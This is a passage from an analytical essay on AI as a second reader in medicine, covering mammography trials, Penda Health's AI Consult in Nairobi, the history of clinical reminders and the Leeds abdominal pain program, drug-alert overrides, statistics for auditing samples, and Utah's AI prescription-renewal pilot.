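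This arrangement carries a risk that ordinary second reading doesn't have. If the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, it fails to mark the cancer and also removes the second radiologist who might have seen it. The researchers had to wait for later diagnoses to learn how often everyone had missed a cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports these interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

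There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). The press release published by ecancer calls this a 12% reduction, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial set out to show that screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it, and it did. That is still impressive given the 44% reduction in reading work. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, according to epocrates.

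Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore not have shown up within two years. Finding them early may help many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. The often-quoted rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, can't be used to separate the two, because every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm.

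Better software probably explains much of the difference between the two generations, especially the fall in false alarms. But the newer studies come from European programmes where radiologists call back few women and colleagues already meet to settle disagreements, so they don't show that the same software would work as well for an American radiologist reading alone. They also don't show that the order of reading made the difference, because MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read, much as radiologists in the planted-error experiment could see a suggested rating.

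### Should the physician or the AI go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order directly. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use a customised GPT-4 from the start. The other first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works, then gave their answers to the program, read its diagnoses and decided whether to change anything. The program also compared the physician's reasoning with its own and commented on each diagnosis.

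| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. That group was also about a minute faster per case, though this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

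That result may not count against second reading, because the AI alone did better than either group, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. Following a worse program closely would have lowered them. The researchers didn't plant errors or report separate results for the cases the AI got wrong, so the trial can't show which order protects physicians better against bad advice. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. As in Friedman and colleagues' study, some of those changes may have come from the physicians thinking again, because the 75% baseline was the same group's first answers.

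In the trial, GPT-4 also apparently lost some of its independence when it saw the physician's answers first, as a radiologist does after seeing a colleague's report. The researchers had told the AI to form its own view, but in the second-opinion group it had already received the physician's answers. In 48% of 29 sampled cases from that group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of 29 matched cases.

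Developers can easily fix this by having the program work out its answer separately from the physician's, as ONCOCIN did, and store it before the comparison. An LLM that reads a physician's notes and comments on them, as many current tools do, does not work out its answer separately.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM as a second reader for clinicians much more like the nurse in the rural clinic. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice and often has no specialist to ask.

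Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, AI Consult. Its first version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. In the second version, GPT-4o checks the notes whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means it found no problem. Yellow means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

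Timing the check was difficult. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A second reader has to comment after the user decides but before the user acts, which at Penda meant answering in about three seconds.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the tool worked well. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert recommending a heart check because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri had not thought of the diagnosis but knew how to check it, so the answer was hard to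 find but fairly easy to test.

In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers in 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those percentages imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The physicians judged only what officers had written down, so better notes may explain part of the improvement. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

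Officers ignored many of the alerts at first. In the first weeks, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, almost the same as among officers whose alerts the system recorded but never displayed. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how their record compared with everyone else's. The unresolved share fell to 20%. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 13% after the coaching began. A clinic that installs such a tool without coaching and feedback might get little from it. But coaching people to clear red alerts also encourages them to accept alerts that are wrong.

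Officers could not rely on a green tick to mean that the treatment was right. By the physicians' standards, there was a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended in green for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red.

### Better notes, but healthier patients?

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Michigan Public reports this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with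 the tool. One of the researchers told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it would rate the officers' diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher with AI. But the trial found no improvement in several tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure. The tool cost about four cents a patient, so even a small benefit to patients could be worth the money.

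The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. Since nearly all of the advice was good, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to follow good advice. Officers may have failed to follow it partly because Penda did not repeat the incentives of the earlier study.

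Officers still let through much of the bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024, when officers still had to ask for the tool's comments. The physicians found harmful advice in 115 records, and in 67 of those it appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers kept at most 42% of it out of their notes, about the same as the 44% of planted errors that raters caught in the teaching videos. But in 118 cases, the tool's comments led officers to remove a risk completely from their own notes. Officers changed nothing in 62% of the records.

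Models newer than GPT-4o would presumably give less harmful advice, but that alone would not make officers better at telling good objections from bad ones.

### What the first reader has to know

A second reader is most useful when the first reader knows enough for their agreement to mean something. Take a yes-or-no question and a program that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that its errors are independent of the user's:

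| First reader | How often they disagree | Program right when they agree | Program right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, right 88% of the time | 20% | 98.5% | 55% |
| Novice, right 50% of the time | 50% | 90% | 90% |

If the expert and the program agree, they are almost certainly right. They disagree on a fifth of cases, where the program is little better than a coin toss, and a colleague can concentrate on those. If the colleague is right on 88% of them, overall accuracy rises to 96%.

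Making the novice commit to an answer first doesn't help, because the novice still lacks the knowledge to judge the program's advice. The program is right 90% of the time whether the novice agrees with it or not. If the novice sent every disagreement to the same colleague, half of the patients would be referred and accuracy would be 89%, slightly below the 90% the novice could get by accepting every recommendation.

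AI Consult could help real nurses and clinical officers because they know far more than this novice about most of their patients, though they may not keep that knowledge after years of relying on a second reader. They also benefit when a warning comes with something they can check. If a nurse plans to start HIV drugs today and the program displays the guideline about cryptococcal meningitis, the nurse can read it and wait. But if the nurse correctly plans to wait, the program could flag that plan too, citing a real guideline that most patients should start at once, and the nurse might give in.

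Breast-screening programmes employ more radiologists to settle such disputes. A clinic with one nurse can't do that, so it needs a specialist who will take the nurse's calls, and a system that flags few enough disagreements for the specialist to keep taking them.

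## Why did reminders, lists and structured forms last?

A program can also help by reminding the user of something forgotten. Suppose a patient visits a doctor about a sore knee and also takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove more water and often more potassium. The doctor knows that people on diuretics need potassium tests but is thinking about the knee. If the screen displays "check potassium", the doctor sees at once whether the test is due or the reminder is wrong, for example because the patient had the test yesterday.

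Reminders work because recognising the right answer usually takes less knowledge than producing it, much as people can recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. Suppose a doctor remembers a test in 60% of the visits where it is due (the unaided accuracy), but can judge a suggested test correctly 95% of the time (the detection rate). The paradox is worst when these two rates rise and fall together, and a reminder lets the detection rate stay high even when unaided accuracy is low.

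A reminder differs from other advice only for people who already have the relevant knowledge. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, define a reminder as concerning something that doctors "would be expected to know". A patient with a sore knee doesn't have that knowledge, so to them "check potassium" is the same as any other advice.

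### Forgetting or not knowing

*Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976) is the classic test of computer reminders. The program used 390 rules from the medical literature. It searched patients' records for anything the rules covered and printed suggestions for the doctor to ask about a symptom, order a test or change a treatment. One group of residents received the printouts for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped.

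Physicians acted on 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them. McDonald blamed many of the errors on "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than on deficiencies that training could correct. Two results support this. If the problem was ignorance, third-year residents should have done better than first-years, but the difference was not significant. Which group had the reminders first also made no significant difference. If the reminders had worked by teaching the rules, the residents who started with them should have kept some of the benefit after losing them.

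A later study, *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), added references to the medical literature and kept copies of the articles nearby. The references made no significant difference to how often physicians acted, and did not lead them to read the articles. Physicians could have ignored the articles because they had only forgotten to act and had nothing to look up, or because they did whatever the printout suggested. These comparisons measure how often physicians acted on reminders, not whether they would have noticed a bad one. Tang, in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, favours forgetting as the explanation, and thinks physicians accepted the program easily because its guidelines probably matched what they already intended to do.

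Later trials found much smaller effects. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 108 studies of decision support, with about 1.2 million patients. According to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, the median gain was 3 points. Results varied greatly between trials, and some programs achieved nothing. For example, *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care* (Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in the quality of care.

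McDonald counted only the events the program had picked out, which leaves more room for improvement than counting every patient. Clinicians also ignore much of what these programs offer. A 2022 review quoted by Healthcare Economist found 34% uptake, though only an eighth of otherwise eligible studies had reported it. Still, among 10,000 patients due a vaccination, an increase of 5.8 percentage points means 580 more vaccinations, at little cost once the software is running.

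### The abdominal pain program from Leeds

F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds built a program to diagnose the cause of acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, 25 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and 50 have pain with no serious cause. The pain moves to the lower right side in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, which is 15 patients and 5 patients. Among patients with this symptom, appendicitis is therefore three times as likely as pain with no serious cause, though it was half as likely before the symptom was considered. The program repeated this calculation for each finding and each disease on its list.

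In 1971 the group tried the program on 304 patients, without showing doctors the output. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior clinician who saw each patient was right in 79.6%. Over a longer trial, which ended in August 1972, the doctors improved. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial. Taking part had evidently helped the doctors, but the computer's answers may not have been the reason, because the doctors had also been recording symptoms in a standard way and finding out whether their diagnoses were right.

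Eight hospitals then tried the program, and more than 250 doctors there saw 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that the first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that burst fell by half. But the program came in a package that included a form listing the findings to record and, for some doctors, feedback on their past diagnoses. Four of the hospitals gave different doctors different parts of the package. Of 15 candidates, only a later trial by Wellwood and colleagues met Liu and colleagues' standards for measuring effects on care. It also gave different parts of the package to different doctors, 40 in all, and counted how many patients they admitted to hospital.

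| What doctors had | First diagnosis right (four hospitals, 1986) | Patients admitted (Wellwood's trial, 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| Form | 56.7% | 38.2% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% | 38.5% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more | 34.2% |

(Fewer admissions were an improvement, because about half of such patients have nothing serious and burst appendices did not become more common.)

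The form accounts for about half of the gain in both columns, but the cause of the rest is disputed. In the 1986 figures the computer added 8 points, and Adams and colleagues gave the computer and the form about equal credit. In Wellwood's trial the computer had no effect on admissions, and feedback accounted for the other half. Liu and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the 1986 data by Friedman and Wyatt, which split a 27-point improvement into 14 points for the form, 13 for feedback and 1 for the computer (the parts are rounded). The form and feedback together therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the gain in the interpretation that credits the computer most, and nearly all of it in the other two.

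None of these splits is certain. In Wellwood's trial, doctors who had the computer saw its output before making their diagnosis in only 39% of cases, so the trial may understate what the computer could do. The trial also seems not to be fully independent of Adams and colleagues' work. Its patient and admission counts almost exactly match those they give for Whipps Cross Hospital in London, and its "no support" group matches the hospital's figures from before the program arrived. If they are the same patients, only the comparison between the three supported groups was randomized.

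Part of the form's effect came simply from having a space for a diagnosis. Before the program arrived, the first doctor recorded no diagnosis in 14% of cases, which counted as an error. With the form, that fell to 2%. The form also listed findings to look for, which would remind a doctor who had forgotten to ask whether the pain had moved.

A form like this gives no opinion about the patient, so it can't mislead doctors with a wrong one. The program did give a diagnosis, and away from Leeds it was often wrong. In the 1986 study, its leading diagnosis was right in 68% of the cases where doctors used it. Sutton (1989), *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reports a test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right 48 to 59% of the time, compared with 65% for clinicians. Doctors there who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have done better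 without them, but they could still have used the form.

Sutton's review the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, concluded that future work should concentrate on structured data collection and feedback instead of the computer. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) still found that forms with live computer advice worked better than forms alone. But forms with a computer-based teaching package worked at least as well as forms with live advice, which suggests that doctors could learn beforehand much of what they got from the program at the bedside.

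Hospitals mostly gave the program up. Seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after a year (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*). Paper was also far cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that a paper checklist is 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a handheld computer, but they compare the price of one sheet with that of a computer that can serve many patients, so the true ratio must be much lower.

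### Lists of possible diagnoses

Programs that suggest diagnoses can also use recognition if they offer a list and leave the choice to the doctor, as Quick Medical Reference did. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006) tested a later example, Isabel, with junior doctors in four British children's units. The doctors typed in a child's symptoms and their own list of diagnoses, then saw ten suggestions from Isabel and could revise their list. Four consultants separately decided which diagnoses a safe assessment had to include.

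The doctors had left out at least one of these in 45.2% of 104 cases before seeing the suggestions, and in 32.7% afterwards. Isabel prompted them to add the diagnosis the child turned out to have in only three cases. Its main benefit was therefore to make doctors consider dangerous possibilities that most of the children did not have. The study had no control group, although the researchers did check whether the diagnoses that doctors changed were among Isabel's suggestions. (One of the authors' affiliations is the company that makes Isabel.)

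Other results are less encouraging. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes a randomized trial of 80 patients with a possible blockage of the small bowel. A program that helped doctors weigh the possible diagnoses was no more accurate than an X-ray with contrast dye, though the program was much faster.

Doctors also seldom consult these programs. In the Isabel study, they tried to in 8.6% of assessments, and because of technical problems they saw the advice in less than a third of those. Burkett and Todd's *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* (2023) reports searches concerning only 107 patients in six months at an American emergency department. People who have forgotten something rarely think to ask for a list, but McDonald's reminders arrived without anyone asking.

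### How long should a list be?

If a program gives only one answer and the user accepts it when it is wrong, the patient gets the wrong treatment. A wrong item on a list usually leads to a moment's extra thought, or at worst an unnecessary test, because the right answer can still be on the list or occur to the doctor. This protection depends on people considering more than the first item. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses usually gave the first one even when it was wrong. Isabel grouped its suggestions by body system, not by probability, so no item stood out as the answer.

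The small costs add up, though. Suppose the first item on a list has an 8% chance of being a diagnosis the doctor has overlooked, the second 4%, the third 2%, and so on, halving each time. Catching an overlooked diagnosis is worth 100 units, and considering an item costs 1 unit, including the occasional needless test. The net value of the list then depends on its length and on how often the reader recognises the right item:

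| Items on the list | Reader who recognises 90% | Reader who recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| 10 | +4.4 | −5.2 |
| 20 | −5.6 | −15.2 |

An item is worth adding only if its chance of being right, times the reader's chance of recognising it, times the value of catching it, exceeds the burden of considering it. The item's chance of being right must therefore be above about 1.1% for the better reader and about 3.3% for the weaker one. The same ten items that help the better reader harm the weaker one. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because someone who can't dismiss a wrong item by thinking about it has to order a test.

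### Why physicians override alerts

Physicians override most drug-interaction alerts, which warn a prescriber that two drugs may be dangerous together, although these alerts ought to work like McDonald's reminders. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts from a Saudi hospital in 2020. Rates around 90% have also been found elsewhere. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* links these high rates to warnings of little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

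But a physician can override an alert and keep the prescription while still heeding the warning. The most common reason physicians gave in the Saudi hospital was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%). If we count these overrides along with the accepted alerts, about 63% of the alerts had some effect. That is an upper limit, because a busy physician may give whatever reason closes the window fastest.

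A hospital also can't tell from an override rate whether a physician is using good judgment or has alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many useless ones. If 10 of every 100 alerts matter, a physician who reads them all, acts on those 10 and overrides the rest has an override rate of 90%. So does a physician who overrides nine in ten without reading them, and so misses 9 of the 10 that matter. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need to have an expert judge which alerts in a sample mattered, then calculate each physician's override rate separately for the important and unimportant ones.

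Fatigue is still a danger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding false alarms can become automatic and lead clinicians to overlook true ones. A fatigued physician may still be able to recognise a dangerous combination, but no longer gives the alert enough attention to do so.

Clinicians accept alerts more often when the alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Many of the overrides in the second group may have been sensible, since a patient who has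 already taken a drug safely is less of a worry, but some clinicians may have been reluctant to change a familiar prescription.

Making physicians explain their overrides might also help. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a review of 162 randomized trials in which the more successful systems tended to require such explanations. ONCOCIN's physicians disliked giving them, so it is probably best to require them only for the few alerts that matter most.

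The warning a specialist could write for the rural clinic about HIV drugs and cryptococcal meningitis is just as specific, so nurses would see it rarely and have little reason to dismiss it out of habit. A nurse who had learned the rule in training would recognise it, but one who had never heard of it would have to trust the warning or telephone someone who knew.

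## Can auditing a sample replace checking every case?

The rural clinic cannot have a specialist check every recommendation, but it could pay one to recheck a few hundred finished cases a year. The clinic could use this audit to estimate how often the program is wrong about its own patients, without relying on the nurse to judge the advice. To compare the program with unaided nurses, it would also need the nurses' error rate.

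### What a clean sample shows

If the specialist rechecks *n* randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong, the program may still make errors that the sample missed. If its error rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate for which this chance is at least 5%, which is very close to 3/n.

Specialists miss some errors too. If the specialist notices only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(ns).

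| Cases rechecked, no error found | Upper bound if the auditor notices every error | Upper bound if the auditor notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The bound hardly depends on how many cases the program has handled. A sample of 250 cases with no errors gives about the same bound for a program with a million users as for one with ten thousand, so auditing a large program takes very little work per user. Very low error rates require large samples to establish. The bound falls to 0.1% after 3,000 cases with no errors, and a single error among them raises it to about 0.16%. The formula also requires random selection, so the bound is invalid if the clinic sends the specialist only the cases with the tidiest notes.

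### Rechecking cervical smears

Laboratories have audited samples of cervical smears for decades. A technician searches tens of thousands of cells under a microscope for a few that could become cancer, and neither the woman nor her doctor can tell whether a negative result is right. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories were paying technicians by the slide and letting them read far too many. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Its regulations require an experienced person to recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative before the laboratory reports those results.

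Suppose technicians call 10,000 slides negative and are wrong about 100 of them. A random tenth of the slides contains about 10 of those errors, and a rechecker who spots 80% of errors finds 8. The other 92 women still get a false negative, 90 because nobody rechecked their slides and 2 because the rechecker missed the error.

This measures the error rate fairly well. Dividing the observed rate of 8 in 1,000 by the 80% of errors the rechecker catches gives the correct rate of 1%, although with so few errors the data would fit anything from about 0.4% to 2%. But the recheck corrects only 8% of all the errors.

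British laboratories instead gave every negative slide a quick second look. If a full recheck takes six minutes, staff following the American rule find 8 errors in 100 hours of work. If a quick look takes one minute and staff catch only 30% of errors that way, they find 30 errors in 167 hours by looking at every slide, more than twice as many per hour.

An audit can help a laboratory decide whether to recheck every slide, because the benefit of rechecking depends on how common errors are, as in Huang and colleagues' model. If a recheck costs $10 and finds 80% of errors, it pays for itself when correcting an error is worth more than $1,250 at a 1% error rate, or more than $12,500 at a 0.1% rate. Missing an abnormal slide in screening also does less harm than many medical errors, because precancerous cells usually take years to become cancer and most women have another smear in the meantime.

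### Choosing which slides to recheck

A rechecker finds more errors by concentrating on slides that are likely to have been misread. The American rule requires the 10% sample to include slides from women at higher than average risk as well as randomly chosen slides. When a laboratory finds cancer or a serious precancerous change in a woman's slide, it must also review her negative slides from the previous five years.

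Targeting the riskiest slides finds more errors but makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. If the riskiest tenth of the slides contained 50 of the 100 errors, the rechecker would find 40 instead of 8. Anyone who mistook those slides for a random sample, though, would estimate the laboratory's error rate at 5% instead of 1%. A laboratory that wants both to correct errors and to measure their rate should therefore keep separate counts for its random and targeted slides.

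In 1995 the FDA approved two machines for choosing which slides to recheck. PAPNET showed a person 128 images of the most suspicious-looking cells on a slide that a technician had called negative. AutoPap 300 QC scored whole slides, so that a laboratory could recheck the highest-scoring ones instead of a random tenth. In 1998 the FDA allowed a version of AutoPap to read slides before the technicians did. It could release the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, without anyone looking at them.

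The British MAVARIC trial tested two later machines of this kind on more than 73,000 samples from women in Greater Manchester. One could release slides without anyone viewing them, and both directed technicians to the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. Kitchener and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2011 that reading with the machines was 8% less sensitive than reading without them for moderate or worse precancerous changes. They recommended against machine-assisted reading, even though it was much faster.

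Releasing slides unseen caused little of that loss. The researchers estimated that doing so would miss less than 1% of the serious changes in routine samples. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from slides that people examined only in the places the machine had selected. Mammography readers similarly overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

An ordinary audit would probably not have revealed that reading with the machines missed more serious changes. The MAVARIC trial estimated the loss in sensitivity at 6.3 percentage points, assuming that ordinary reading finds 79% of serious changes. If 2% of women have such changes, ordinary reading misses 42 per 10,000 women and reading with the machines misses about 55. A rechecker who looked at a tenth of the negative slides would find about one more error per 10,000 women than with ordinary reading. MAVARIC could measure the difference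 because it had tens of thousands of samples read both ways.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, and must pass difficult cases to a physician. The patients are in much the same position as the nurse, because most can't tell whether a renewal is safe.

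The state waived its rules on who may prescribe, on condition that physicians audit the results. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Which cases | What physicians review | Upper bound if they find no error |
|---|---|---|---|
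| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

The bounds are slightly optimistic because they include every patient, and the AI recommended renewal in only 72% of early cases. At that rate, 250 requests would produce 180 renewals, and finding no errors in those 180 would give a bound of 1.7%.

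Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10% of interactions after that, but the agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, which is a much weaker test of any one category. For example, four of the roughly 190 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients requested all the drugs equally often, about five of the first 250 patients would be taking one of those four. Finding no errors in five cases is consistent with an error rate as high as 45%. Finding none in 250 renewals in that category would lower that limit to 1.2%.

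In phase three, the bound on the error rate depends on how many renewals the AI handles. Suppose it handles 20,000 a year. (Its founders told Fortune it could have tens of thousands of patients in its first year.) Physicians would review 83 to 167 renewals a month, so a month with no errors found would give an upper bound of 1.8 to 3.6%. A full year with none found would lower it to 0.15 to 0.3%. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the AI would make 20 wrong renewals a year, and a 10% sample would include about two of them.

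In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. That is a good answer for phase one. In phase two, the patient may already have the drug when the physician finds the mistake, and in phase three a physician will never see most renewals.

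### What the first results mean

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those cases. A second physician reviewed the disagreements, and at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered this overcautious in 31% of those cases.

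In the 9% of cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, so the disagreements were not necessarily errors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI, but if competent reviewers disagree about several cases in a hundred, we can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the AI is wrong once in a hundred cases or once in a thousand.

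The 97% figure is also biased upward, because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the score but never lower it, though some second physicians might have objected to renewals that the first had approved.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If the sample contained 250 requests, neither physician approved about 5 of the 180 recommended renewals, and the true rate of such cases could be as high as 6%.

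In a similar pilot with the company Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists the same measure as a benchmark but sets no number. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first threshold. Even a system that passed with four disagreements in 250 requests could have a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%.

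In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. Phase one covers 250 patients, so either fewer patients had used the service in six months than its founders hoped, or the state was keeping it in that phase longer.

### Testing the auditors

These results don't show how many bad renewals the reviewers would notice. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, which can make people less likely to disagree with it. If they noticed only 44% of errors, as the raters of the teaching videos did, finding no errors in 250 cases would bound the error rate at 2.7% instead of 1.2%. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation,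 and the state has since started one.

A direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant known errors in their work. Doctronic could mix 100 invented patients who should not get a renewal into the queue and remove them before anything reached a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 80, the state could set s at 0.8. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

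The reviewers also shouldn't know which cases are planted. American law requires people who read smears to take a regular test, but they know they are taking it. The test normally has only ten slides, with a pass mark of 90%. If each slide counted as right or wrong, someone who reads 80% of slides correctly would pass 38% of the time, and someone who reads 95% correctly would fail 9% of the time.

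Two auditors can also estimate how many errors they miss by checking the same cases separately, without planting any errors. Suppose one finds 8 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The first found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%, and the second found 6 of the first's 8, which suggests 75%. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13, of which they found 12 together. But the true total is higher if some errors are invisible to both auditors.

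In Utah, both auditors could miss an error because they lack the information needed to detect it. The physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pharmacy database records the medicines patients have collected, but not the laboratory results, new diagnoses or hospital notes that a full medical record may contain. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the patient doesn't mention it, a renewal can look fine to every reviewer. For such errors s is close to zero, and reviewing thousands more cases would not help. The state could instead pick a hundred renewals at random and obtain the patients' full records. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but letting them decline both.

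### Rare and severe errors

A low average error rate can hide a group of patients for whom the program is always wrong. Suppose one in 500 of the rural clinic's new HIV patients also has cryptococcal meningitis, and the program gives all of them the dangerous advice to start HIV drugs at once. A random sample of 250 new patients has a 61% chance of including none of them. The specialist could find no errors in the sample, correctly conclude that the program is wrong less than 1.2% of the time, and still miss this group.

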